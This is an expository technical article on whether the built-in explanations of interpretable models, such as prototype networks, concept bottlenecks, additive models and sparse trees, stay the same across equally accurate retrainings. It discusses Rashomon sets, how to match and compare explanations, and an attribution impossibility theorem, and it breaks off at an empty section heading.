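# Whether built-in explanations stay the same across equally accurate retrainings

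## Built-in explanations and equally accurate models

Some machine-learning models have built-in explanations, meaning that the reason for a prediction is part of the computation that produces it. Two such models might identify bird species from photographs with equal accuracy, one relying on wing pattern and the other on beak shape, so test accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* to show that a data set can support several lines of reasoning.

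The same thing could happen to a single developer who runs one training recipe twice, using a new random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or a new sample of the data the second time. If the accuracy stays the same but the cited reason changes from wing to beak, a reader who took the first explanation as a fact about the species has instead learned about one trained model.

### How the models produce their reasons

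Prototype networks compare a new input with learned reference examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. A standard image network, the backbone, turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. The model measures the distance $d$ from each prototype to every cell of the grid, converts each distance to a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+c}$ with $c$ a small constant, and keeps the highest score for each prototype. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. During training, the procedure moves every prototype onto the nearest patch of a training image of its own species, so that a person can look at it. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a prototypical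 woodpecker head, the wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing, and the weighted scores went directly into the species total.

A concept bottleneck model predicts human-named concepts and uses them to predict the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the prediction as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the input $x$ to concept scores and $f$ maps those scores to a label. The paper's bird model predicts 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, and a single linear layer then chooses the species. Each concept contributes its score times its weight in that layer, so the explanation is a ranked list of contributions. A user can also overwrite a concept score. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an x-ray artifact can correct that score and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes. Training requires images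 labeled with concepts as well as answers.

An additive model has the form $b + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, a constant plus a separate curve for each feature. The height of each curve at a person's feature values explains the model's prediction for that person. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows an additive model for a loan data set from the credit-scoring company FICO. The model adds the scores from eleven features and converts the total into a risk of default. It classifies 72.3% of test cases correctly.

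A sparse decision tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, and the explanation is the path from the first question to the final leaf. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found a tree with only seven leaves and about 72% accuracy. In a tree, the effect of an answer can depend on earlier answers, which the additive model doesn't allow. The two models could therefore give an applicant the same decision but quite different kinds of reasons for it.

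Other models select part of their input before they predict. For text, one component picks some of the words and a second classifies the document from those words alone. For a molecule drawn as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, the first component keeps some edges and discards or downweights the rest. Developers usually train both components together and add a penalty or limit on how much of the input reaches the second. The selected words or subgraph serve as the explanation, which shows where the evidence is but not how the second component used it. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize attention-based image models for highlighting a region without pointing to any known case that the region resembles.

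### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

It is more common to train a model without regard to explanation and apply a separate method afterwards to explain it. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on variations of one input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes both as attempts to approximate a model's reasoning. Such an approximation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not correctly describe how that particular model reached its output.

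Rudin and colleagues give the example of a lender who tells a refused loan applicant that factors A and B decided the matter, when other factors decided it or also counted. The applicant cannot tell that the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If the model were a seven-leaf tree, the applicant could check the explanation by following the path to the decision. For this reason, they want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, except where no one needs a reason or no practical interpretable model exists.

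How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model depends on the data. On the FICO table, there was no apparent loss. An interpretable two-layer additive model reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for boosted trees and 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network, and these differences are well within the spread across test folds. Avoiding a loss is harder with images. Chen and colleagues report a loss of up to 3.5 percentage points when they replaced an ordinary bird classifier with a ProtoPNet on the same backbone, although the ProtoPNet did better on two of the six backbones. The most accurate concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues misclassified 19.9% of bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for their standard network.

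Rudin and colleagues also hold that the explanations of interpretable models "must be faithful and complete by design." This is convincing for a small tree but less so for models that attach human names to learned quantities. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study on the same bird photographs, points out that a score named for a curved beak may respond to some other pattern that correlates with the species. In that case, the prediction still depends on the score, but the name misdescribes what the score detects. Some variants of the design also let information bypass the named scores. There is therefore more reason to consider a built-in explanation faithful than a post-hoc one, but its faithfulness still needs checking when it uses names or pictures to represent learned quantities.

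### The Rashomon set

The existence of many equally good models is usually called the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), taking it from the Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. The simplest illustration is a regression that may use only five of thirty available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and typically many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three possible equations of this sort. Only one variable, $x_8$, appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

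Breiman reported the effect in two other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a decision tree quite different from the original, with almost the same test error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new random initial weights, and counted 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, "each of which gave a different picture." These are brief recollections without full experimental detail, but they cover both retraining on new data and retraining with a new seed.

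Breiman used the effect to argue against the statistical habit of fitting one simple model and reading it as a description of nature. His argument, as Rudin (2025) puts it in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, is that someone with many equally good models cannot determine which of them generated the data. He advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the result later. Rudin and colleagues draw almost the opposite practical lesson, that when there are many good models, some are likely to be simple, so an analyst can often find one that is both accurate and readable.

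Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the observation into a definition. The Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\mathrm{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models considered, such as all trees up to a certain size. The loss $L$ measures error, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over cases $Z$ from the population. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the most by which a model's average loss may exceed that of the reference model $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the loss is the error rate, the reference model errs on 20% of cases and $\epsilon$ is 0.03, the set contains every model in the class with an error rate of at most 23%. In practice, researchers estimate the loss from a finite data set, and many use the best model they can find as the reference.

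Choosing the tolerance is a matter of judgment. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that it depends on the application, and that a one-percentage-point difference may matter in cancer screening but not in sorting holiday photographs. Feng and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.03 for a loss that adds label errors to concept errors, and they equate this to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on labels and 1.5 on concepts. A looser tolerance can only enlarge the set of models that count as equally good, so findings of disagreement among them need to be interpreted with the tolerance in mind.

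The Rashomon set is also much larger than the set of models a developer gets by retraining. It includes every model in the class that performs well enough, even if no training run would produce it. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, use the term "empirical Rashomon set" for the trained models that perform well enough. The full set bounds how much explanations could differ, but measuring how much they usually differ requires repeated training.

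### Different predictions and different explanations

Two models in a Rashomon set can differ in their predictions or in the explanations for them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, defines multiplicity in general terms. Two models exhibit it when they are close on every chosen measure of performance but differ by more than a set threshold on some other measure. If that other measure compares outputs for individual cases, the result is predictive multiplicity. For example, one model may approve a loan that the other refuses, even though both are equally accurate overall. If the measure compares explanations, the result is explanation multiplicity, which can occur even when the models agree on every prediction. Measuring the difference between two explanations takes care, because parts of one may have no obvious counterparts in the other.

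Feng and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models that all recognize a beaver but for different reasons. One model relies mostly on absences: the animal does not fly, has no stripes and does not live in a desert. Another gives positive weight to its chewing teeth and small size. The displayed concept predictions are all correct, so the models agree on those facts and differ in which ones they use. But Feng and colleagues trained these models together, with a term in the objective that rewarded them for producing different concept scores. The example therefore shows that equally accurate models with different reasons exist within the tolerance, but it gives no evidence that two ordinary training runs would differ this much.

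The two kinds of multiplicity do not necessarily increase together, and neither can be inferred from the number of good models. Apicella and colleagues found that varying a network's initial weights often produced fewer models within the tolerance than varying the order of the data, but more disagreement among those models' predictions.

### Faithful to one model, different in the next

If the first classifier did decide by the wing and the second by the beak, the explanations that cite those features are both faithful. An auditor with complete access to either model would find no error in its explanation, but could not learn from that model alone whether the next training run would produce the same one.

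Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a single model. Stability means that explanations stay the same across the models produced by repeating a training recipe. Either can occur without the other. For example, a post-hoc method that always highlighted the center of the photograph would be perfectly stable but seldom faithful.

Built-in explanations make it easier to tell whether retraining changed how a model computes its predictions. When a post-hoc explanation changes, the model's computation may have changed, or the explanation method may have approximated the same computation differently. A tree path or an additive curve is part of the computation itself, so a different explanation means a different computation. Prototypes and concepts leave slightly more doubt about whether the computation changed, because two models can have similar internal quantities but different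 pictures or names for them.

A change in explanation can matter to people even when the decision stays the same. Ganesh and colleagues mention clinicians confused by conflicting explanations, and applicants who follow advice based on one model to get approved, then find it no longer valid after an update. Researchers disagree about whether such a change should lower trust in the first explanation.

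### What can change between runs

Training a neural network usually involves three sources of randomness. The weights start at random values, and the program reshuffles the training examples for each pass. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to discourage the network from depending on any one of them. A new data sample is a fourth source of change, which fixing the seed does not remove.

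Apicella and colleagues varied the first three separately, training a pool of 100 networks for each, and then trained another pool in which all three varied. They did this on three tabular data sets and two sets of images. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally led to the least overlap in the features that mattered most to the prediction. On the images, the effects of the three differed less. The explanations came from post-hoc methods applied to ordinary networks, so the ranking is only a hint about what to expect from built-in explanations.

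A self-explaining model may be random in only some of its parts. ProtoPNet starts with a backbone pretrained on a large general image collection, which fixes most of the initial weights, but its prototypes start from random values. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* that once the backbone and prototypes are fixed, fitting the final layer is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. Any substantial effect of the seed must therefore come from the backbone and prototypes.

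Some models don't depend on the random seed. Linear and logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights have exactly one best solution, and a solver run to completion reaches it from any starting point. The same holds for an additive model whose curves are weighted sums of predetermined shapes, fitted with the same kind of penalty. Additive models built from small neural networks, or fitted on random subsets of the data, do depend on the seed. A program that searches for the provably best sparse tree returns the same tree each time, provided it breaks ties by a fixed rule.

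Ordinary tree software builds a tree by choosing the question that looks best at each step. *Decision Trees*, from the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that this shortcut cannot guarantee the best tree overall. The shortcut is almost deterministic, but *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?* (Lemaître, 2018) explains that scikit-learn shuffles the features before comparing them, so the seed decides which question enters the tree when two tie. Even a model with no random step can change with a new data sample, because fitting the new sample is a new optimization problem with its own best solution.

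## How two trained models' explanations are compared

To measure how far two trained models' explanations agree, a developer first sets an accuracy tolerance and discards any model outside it. The developer then picks inputs on which the remaining models make the same prediction, and works out which part of one explanation corresponds to which part of the other. An agreement score means little without these steps, and it must also be compared with the scores that chance and complete agreement would give.

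Researchers set the accuracy tolerance first because a badly trained model's explanations will probably differ anyway. If one run of a bird classifier stalls at 60% accuracy and another reaches 80%, a difference in their prototypes is evidence of failed training. Researchers should also set the tolerance before they look at any explanations, since they could otherwise adjust it until the result looks right.

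Comparing explanations only where the two models make the same prediction keeps predictive multiplicity out of the measurement, since an explanation for "finch" ought to differ from one for "sparrow." But inputs on which models agree tend to be easy, so the comparison leaves out the disputed cases, where people may most want a reason.

### Matching the parts

Many built-in explanations can be compared without first matching their parts. The curves of an additive model and the questions in a decision tree refer to named features. A concept bottleneck model trained on labeled concepts has "wing color" in the same position after every run, and two models that select bonds from the same molecule choose from the same list. Parts that a model learns without names, above all prototypes, are harder to compare.

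Prototype 3 in one training run need not correspond to prototype 3 in another. Swapping two prototypes of the same species, along with their weights in the final layer, leaves every prediction unchanged, so training doesn't tie a particular number to a particular feature, such as the bird's head. ProtoPNet gives each species its own fixed number of prototypes, so each prototype only has to be compared with those of the same species in the other run. ProtoTree and ProtoPool, two later designs, share prototypes among species, so any prototype in one run might correspond to any prototype in the other.

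Comparing the prototypes' raw vectors fails for a different reason. A prototype affects the prediction only through its distance from the feature vectors of image patches. Let $Q$ be a matrix that reorders the coordinates of every vector in the same way. For a patch $z$ and a prototype $p$,

$$\lVert Qz - Qp \rVert = \lVert z - p \rVert$$

A network that used the reordered coordinates would therefore compute the same similarity scores and give the same explanations, although its prototype vectors might be very different from the originals. Two ProtoPNet runs start from the same pretrained backbone, but the layers between the backbone and the prototypes are newly initialized, and nothing makes them learn the same coordinates in both runs.

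Research on sparse autoencoders avoids this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a post-hoc tool that breaks a trained network's internal activity into a long dictionary of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries repeatedly on the activations of the same network. All the dictionaries describe the same space, so it makes sense to pair their entries by the angle between them. Retraining a prototype network changes the space as well as the prototypes.

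Two prototype networks can be compared by running both on the same photographs. This gives each prototype a row of similarity scores, one per photograph. The correlation between two rows shows whether the two prototypes respond to the same photographs, even if the networks order their prototypes differently or use different coordinates.

Suppose models A and B each have three prototypes for a species, with these correlations:

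| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **A3** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Comparison by index uses the diagonal entries (0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), which average 0.30, lower than the 0.36 expected from a random pairing. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, and averages (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.70. With three prototypes, a person can check all six pairings by hand. For longer lists, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) uses the same procedure to pair a model's learned concepts with the true ones, because the first true concept might be "red" while the first learned concept is "blue."

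The average of 0.70 hides the weak third pair, which the algorithm matched only because no other prototypes were left. Some researchers therefore count the pairs above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, two of the three prototypes match. The average and the count can differ on which models are more alike. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports five trainings of a 15-entry autoencoder and counts a pair of entries as matched when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.7. Seeds 1 and 3 matched on more entries than seeds 1 and 2 (93.3% versus 80.0%) but had a lower mean similarity (0.834 versus 0.850).

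One-to-one matching also assumes that the two models' prototypes are equally fine-grained. If A has one prototype for the head and B has separate ones for the beak and the eye, one of B's must be matched to an unrelated prototype or left unmatched. *SEMASIA* (2026) found this pattern when it used cluster centers in two models' representations as prototypes and compared the data points assigned to each. The correspondence was nearly one-to-one with few prototypes and became many-to-one with more. Researchers can instead match each part to its nearest neighbor in the other model, but then several parts can share the same neighbor, and a part that isn't the nearest neighbor of any other goes unnoticed unless they also search in the other direction.

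The choice between the two made little difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), which compared dictionaries of 32,768 entries from two seeds. It could matter more for prototypes, because ProtoPNet produces many near-duplicates, and several pairings among duplicates are about equally good. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) cites a count of more than 200 prototypes in one model that were identical or visually similar.

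The activation scores of two prototypes can be highly correlated even when the prototypes represent different reasons for a classification. Most photographs of a woodpecker show both its head and its wing, so a head prototype and a wing prototype may both score high on woodpeckers and low on everything else. Using photographs of only one species helps, and so does comparing where in each photograph the two prototypes respond most strongly.

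Researchers can also compare the training patches behind ProtoPNet's prototypes. They can check whether two matched prototypes came from the same part of the bird, or show one model's patch to the other and note which prototype responds. Requiring the same patch would be too strict, since two runs may take the head from different photographs. The patches also call for some caution because, as Nauta and Seifert point out, the step from prototype vector to image patch is the only part of the explanation that the design does not guarantee to be faithful.

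Even if two models' prototypes match perfectly, their final layers still need to be compared, because the models might give the same head prototype very different weights. A comparison of their explanations for a single photograph should use each matched prototype's weighted score.

### Measures of agreement

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ most important features that two explanations have in common:

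$$S_k = \frac{|I_k \cap I'_k|}{k}$$

where $I_k$ and $I'_k$ are the two sets of top features. It is easy to understand but ignores the order and size of the importances within each set. A feature that slips from rank $k$ to rank $k+1$ counts as lost. So does a feature that gives way to a near-duplicate, such as a second reading of the same patient's blood pressure.

Jensen-Shannon divergence takes the amounts into account. The researcher rescales the importances in each explanation so that they are non-negative and sum to one, which gives two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$. The divergence is

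$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence between two distributions runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. If one model splits its weight equally between wing and beak and the other between wing and tail, the divergence is 0.5. Rescaling importances into a distribution discards the overall strength of the evidence. If the researcher also takes absolute values to remove negative importances, the direction of each feature's effect is lost, so a feature that counts for a loan in one model and against it in the other looks the same in both.

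Structural Hamming distance suits explanations that are graphs. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) defines it as the number of node pairs that do not have the same type of edge in both graphs. When the explanations are undirected subgraphs, this is the number of edges found in only one of them. The raw count depends on how many edges each explanation may contain. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao et al. (2023) ran GNNExplainer, a post-hoc method, five times on the same trained network. On one data set, the average distance rose from 0.86 for the top edge alone to 4.39 for the top six, while the distance per edge fell from 0.86 to 0.73.

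The distance also counts every edge equally, even those that hardly affect the prediction. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) raises a similar objection in causal modeling, where two graphs with different edges can still lead to correct estimates of the same effects.

Centered kernel alignment avoids matching altogether. Let each row of $X$ hold one image's prototype scores in model A, let the same row of $Y$ hold its scores in model B, and subtract the mean from every column. In its linear form, the measure is

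$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is high when images that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other. But this can be true when no individual part matches. Suppose A has two uncorrelated prototype scores with equal variance, and B's two scores are proportional to their sum and their difference. The alignment is then exactly 1, although the best one-to-one matching has an average correlation of only 0.71. For someone who reads explanations one prototype at a time, the lower figure is the relevant one.

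### Chance and complete agreement

Two random sets of $k$ features out of $d$ have an expected overlap of $k/d$. An overlap of 25% is therefore worth nothing if each set contains a quarter of the features. A common correction is

$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

which gives 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. An overlap of 40% between top quarters becomes 0.20.

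Random sets are often too easy a baseline, since image explanations may overlap just because the object is usually near the center. A harder baseline compares one model's explanation of a photograph with the other model's explanation of a different photograph of the same species. If these scores are barely lower than those for the same photograph, the overlap comes from a general pattern the models share rather than from details specific to the photograph.

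An algorithm that searches for the best pairing will find some agreement even between unrelated parts, so matching needs its own baseline. A researcher can get one by shuffling the photographs in one model's score rows, separately for each prototype, and running the matching again. Shuffling only within each species gives a stricter baseline, because it preserves the agreement that comes from both models recognizing the species.

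One random shuffle is not enough for a control, because a single draw can be unrepresentative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of attention heads in language models, originally used one random draw of heads as a control and obtained 36.05% for the model Pythia 1B, but eight further draws averaged 8%. For another model, the single draw was typical. The study recommends at least five draws when a control shows a large or unexpected effect.

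The number of parts also affects the score. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of autoencoder entries had a match under another seed when the dictionary had 512 entries, but 54.5% did when it had 32,768. The percentage matched is therefore not a fair comparison by itself between a model with ten prototypes and one with 2,000.

Complete agreement is usually simpler with built-in explanations, because identical explanations score 1 on most of these measures and a trained prototype network gives the same image the same explanation every time. Some post-hoc methods can give different explanations for the same network and input. GNNExplainer's distance of 4.39 arose without any retraining, so a study that used it to compare two networks would first have to subtract the explainer's own variation.

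### Two studies with careful designs

Two studies from 2026 carry out most of these steps, although both use post-hoc explanations. Apicella and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time and used resampling to check whether 100 networks per pool were enough. The estimated share of models within the tolerance had a typical standard deviation of 0.097 with ten models and 0.032 with 100, so comparisons based on five or ten runs may be imprecise.

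They repeated their analysis at ten tolerances, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. On the image data, the overlap between explanations hardly changed, so the conclusions there do not depend on the choice of tolerance. The narrowest tolerances are too small for the test data to support. ISOLET, one of the tabular data sets, has about 7,800 recordings of spoken letters, a fifth of them for testing, so 0.1 percentage points amounts to fewer than two recordings.

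For each pair of models, Apicella and colleagues compared explanations only where both predicted the same class. The main patterns were similar across four explanation methods and four values of $k$, so they are less likely to be the product of one method. The researchers did not compute a chance baseline. They suggest that incidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, because the top 10% there contains about 307 values rather than a handful, but the expected overlap between random sets is 10% in either case, and only the scatter around it differs.

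Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 language models for each task with different seeds. The seed set the data order, the dropout and the initial weights of the classification layer, while the rest of each model started from the same pretrained weights. The researchers then kept a subset of models whose test accuracies did not differ significantly, rather than setting a fixed tolerance. This accounts for sampling error, but the standard then depends on the size of the test set, so with few test cases, models several points apart could pass as equivalent.

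They also kept only the texts that all the remaining models labeled alike. This is stricter than comparing models pair by pair, and on some tasks it would discard many examples. Apicella and colleagues found that for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two models in a set disagreed, so this rule would discard all of those images.

For each text, Loncour and colleagues correlated each model's word importances with the average importances of the other models. In their simplest task, ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James," and every model reached 100% accuracy. The explanations agreed almost perfectly and pointed to the name. Shuffling the words lowered the agreement slightly. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Agreement for that class fell to about 0.7, still far above the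 roughly 0 they give for random explanations.

That 0.7 is hard to interpret as a shared reason, because those sentences contain no word that marks the class. Loncour and colleagues noticed that words at the beginning and end of a sentence, and around the replaced word, tended to receive more importance. A baseline that preserved this pattern would probably be well above 0. Averaging also raises the figure. If every pair among 100 equally variable explanations correlated at 0.5, each one would correlate at about 0.70 with the average of the others, so a correlation with the mean is not comparable to a correlation between pairs.

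Agreement also differed between two realistic tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news from opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suspect this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the two sets of texts also differed in length and language.

Both studies use post-hoc explanations, which may not reflect how a model reaches its predictions. Apicella and colleagues also caution that low overlap between explanations is not conclusive evidence that the models use different mechanisms. The same study designs would work for built-in explanations, but prototypes would first have to be matched between models.

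### "Consistency" and "stability" within one model

Several published scores for prototype networks have names that suggest a comparison between retrainings but involve only one trained model. The best known come from Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They draw a box of fixed size around the point in a photograph where a prototype responds most strongly, and use the data set's labels to see which body parts fall inside it. For prototype $p_j$, let $a_i^{p_j}$ be the share of its species' test photographs in which part $i$ falls inside the box. The "consistency score" is the proportion of the $M$ prototypes that land on some part often enough:

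$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\max_i a_i^{p_j} \ge \mu\}$$

Here $\mu$ is a chosen threshold, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The "stability score" is the average share of photographs in which the box contains the same parts after the researchers add noise to the image. On the bird photographs, with one common backbone, the score ranged from 21.6% for ProtoTree to 72.1% for Huang and colleagues' own design.

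These scores are useful for checking whether a prototype means the same thing from one photograph to the next, but they don't compare a network with its retrained successor. If the first network's prototypes always land on the head and the successor's always land on the wing, both networks could still score 100% on both measures. Later work such as *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports the same two scores as measures of prototype quality, and a reader could easily mistake a high "stability" figure for evidence about retraining. Researchers could instead use the part frequencies $a_i^{p_j}$ to match prototypes from different runs, because these frequencies describe every prototype by the same list of body parts.

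The term "inconsistent" is similarly ambiguous in research on graph networks. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network selects the same edges again when given the subgraph itselected. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses "inconsistent" for explanations that change with the training seed.

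The Co-12 criteria, a list of twelve properties of a good explanation, separate these questions. In applying them to prototype networks, Nauta and Seifert place resistance to small changes in the image under continuity. They place whether a prototype always shows the same kind of thing under covariate complexity, which concerns how hard an explanation's features are to understand. Consistency requires identical inputs to receive identical explanations, regardless of the implementation. Testing it means training models with different initial weights or data order and comparing their explanations.

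Nauta and Seifert found little work of this sort in 2023. They cite a comparison of latent distances in ProtoTree across runs and a report that the way ProtoPool shares prototypes among classes hardly varied. Such summaries can stay the same while the individual prototypes change. Nauta and Seifert recommend measuring how much randomness affects both the decisions and the explanations, including randomness from data augmentation, software and hardware. They add that careful programming can remove most of the randomness, though it makes the code slower. A developer could then reproduce a particular explanation, but would still have to train with other seeds to find out whether the explanation depends on the seed.

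## What mathematics says about whether explanations must differ

Suppose an outcome depends on two features, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, plus noise that is unrelated to either:

$$Y = 0.6X_1 + 0.4X_2 + \text{noise}$$

Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The weights are the built-in explanation of a linear model, so the best model ranks the first feature above the second. Now move an amount $d$ from the first weight to the second, which gives $0.6-d$ and $0.4+d$. Every prediction changes by $d(X_2-X_1)$, and the average squared error rises by

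$$d^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_2-X_1) = d^2(1+1-2\rho) = 2d^2(1-\rho)$$

The ranking flips once $d$ exceeds 0.1. If the features are uncorrelated, a shift of 0.1 raises the error by 0.02, which is more than the tolerance of 0.01, so the ranking cannot flip. At a correlation of 0.95, the same shift raises the error by only 0.001, and $d$ can go up to about 0.32. The table shows the weights after the largest shift that the tolerance allows.

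| Correlation | Largest shift | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.95, a model in the Rashomon set can make the second feature look two and a half times as important as the first. At 0.99, it can give the first feature a negative weight. The tolerance of 0.01 is not especially loose, since it is about 1% of the variance that the two features explain at these correlations.

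The gap between the true weights matters as much as the correlation. For a gap $g$, reversing the order increases the loss by at least $g^2(1-\rho)/2$. If the true weights were equal, any shift would put one feature ahead, even if the features were uncorrelated.

### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general result about rankings of this kind. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance score of feature $j$ in model $f$. They define three properties of a ranking:

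- It is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it places one of any two features above the other, with no ties.

By the theorem, if two good models in a class, $f$ and $f'$, score features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model in the class.

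The proof assumes that such a ranking exists and derives a contradiction. Because the ranking is complete, it places one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for both models. But $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$, so a ranking faithful to $f'$ must place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places $k$ above $j$ instead, the same argument applied to $f$ gives a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof with the computer proof assistant Lean.

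The result follows almost directly from its premise, since no single order can agree with two models that order the features differently. It is harder to establish when good models disagree, and Caraker and colleagues do so for features that are exactly interchangeable. If exchanging $j$ and $k$ leaves the distribution of the data the same, swapping these two inputs in a good model gives another model with the same average loss and the two scores reversed. They extend this to training. If a training recipe involves randomness, treats the two features alike and never scores them exactly equal, each order occurs with probability one half.

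Real features are rarely interchangeable, so the result usually depends on the tolerance, as it does with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The swapping argument also works for two uncorrelated features of equal weight, although Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as one way to avoid the theorem. Reversing the ranking of two features loses little accuracy if they are correlated, and it requires only a small change in their importance if they were similarly important to begin with.

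Their experiments fit this account. In data on 32,581 loans, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and their ranking was stable. In a breast cancer data set, two measures of tumor size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98 and average scores of 0.940 and 0.901, and their order flipped 48% of the time.

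### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets to estimate how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, changing only the seed, and scored the features with SHAP. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, the less common ranking of the two appeared in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable.

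That figure is a poor measure of how much of a typical ranking changes, because one unstable pair of features is enough for a data set to count. Data sets with more features have more pairs, and the rate was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. But the survey probably missed some unstable data sets, because 20 models are too few to detect every pair near the threshold.

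SHAP is a post-hoc method, so the survey did not measure built-in explanations. But the SHAP calculation for trees uses no random sampling when the evaluation data are fixed, so the flips came from differences between the trained models. The randomness in training came from building each tree on a random subset of rows and features. When Caraker and colleagues turned this subsampling off, 50 models with different seeds gave identical rankings.

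The paper also predicts how unevenly boosted trees will treat two correlated features. Under an idealized description of training, the feature chosen first receives $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This ratio is about 10.3 at a correlation of 0.95, but the measured ratio was 2.16 for trees with a single split and 1.32 for trees three levels deep. The computer-checked derivation is correct, but its assumptions describe real boosted trees poorly at high correlations. The impossibility theorem doesn't use those assumptions.

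### Which built-in explanations the theorem covers

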